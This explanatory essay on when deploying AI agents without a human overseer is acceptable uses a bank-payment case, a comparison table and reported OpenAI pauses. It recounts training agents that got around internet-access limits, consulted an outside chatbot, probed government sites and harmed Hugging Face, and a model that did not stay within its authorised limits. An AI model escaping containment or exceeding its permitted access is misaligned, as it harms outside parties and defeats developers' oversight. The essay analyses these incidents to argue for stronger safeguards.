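Reports differ on the reason for the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

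These pauses resemble the deferral that Baum and colleagues recommend. They also show that "deploy" has to include training and testing whenever a system can reach the outside world. The agents were only taking a test, but that did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

But the developers themselves decided when it was safe to continue. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later another agent escaped its restrictions. That is a good reason to have outsiders check the new safeguards before a company resumes, as Green would require of a government agency. It doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake, since the two events may have involved different runs and the company stopped the affected one.

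### When is the lack of an overseer decisive?

The argument against deployment is too strong, because it would rule out driverless cars and the village's diagnostic system. A better version would rule out deployment only when a failure could cause severe, irreversible harm, the deployer has no good evidence that other safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and the people at risk have not agreed to bear it.

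The bank should consider how severe the losses could be on the worst plausible day as well as on an average one. The 50 agents make 800 payments in an eight-hour day. If 1% are harmful, customers lose €800 that day if each harmful payment costs €100, or €160,000 if each costs €20,000. All 50 agents run the same software, so one flaw could also make far more than 1% of the payments harmful on the same day.

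**Reversibility.** A mistaken refund is easy to correct, and transfers to new accounts are easier to reverse if they are delayed. An article on Mondaq advises companies to start with agents whose mistakes they can recover from, and ranks payments near the top of its scale of consequences. It says real human oversight is impossible for the most complex and consequential agents, and advises waiting for better monitoring tools before deploying such agents, unless a company has a compelling reason and a very experienced team.

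Some safeguards work without oversight. A cap on payments, for example, protects customers even if the reviewer is asleep. The more severe and lasting the harm could be, the stronger the evidence that such safeguards work has to be. Before the attack on Hugging Face, isolation was supposed to contain OpenAI's agents, but it failed.

People may consent to risks to themselves that nobody may impose on them. The bank could offer customers a choice between a cheaper account run by agents and one that agents have no access to. Adding a clause to the terms of every account would not secure real consent, because customers could refuse only by leaving the bank. Pedestrians can't individually consent to driverless cars, but they never consented to human drivers either. The fairest substitute is a public decision. Some large US cities have so far been reluctant to let Waymo in, partly because of concerns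 about traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs.

| System | Could a failure do severe, lasting harm? | Are there proven safeguards besides an overseer? | Have those at risk agreed? | Is the lack of an overseer decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that issue refunds of up to €100 | No | Yes, the cap | Not needed | No |
| Agents that can empty savings accounts at once | Yes | No | No | Yes |
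| Waymo's taxis on roads where they have a good record | Yes | Yes, tests and limits on where they drive | Passengers have, pedestrians only through public authorities | No, while the record stays good |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Yes | Not so far | No | Yes |

Evidence that safeguards work should come from tests that outsiders can repeat, because any deployer could claim that its safeguards are proven. Green's burden of proof belongs in the rule for the same reason. If the bank doesn't know how often its agents fail or how much of the damage it could undo, it should treat the harm as severe and lasting until it finds out.

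The bank usually has options between deploying all 50 agents and deploying none. It can let the agents issue small refunds this week, keep them away from savings accounts, and give them more power only after it has shown in tests that it can limit the damage when they fail.
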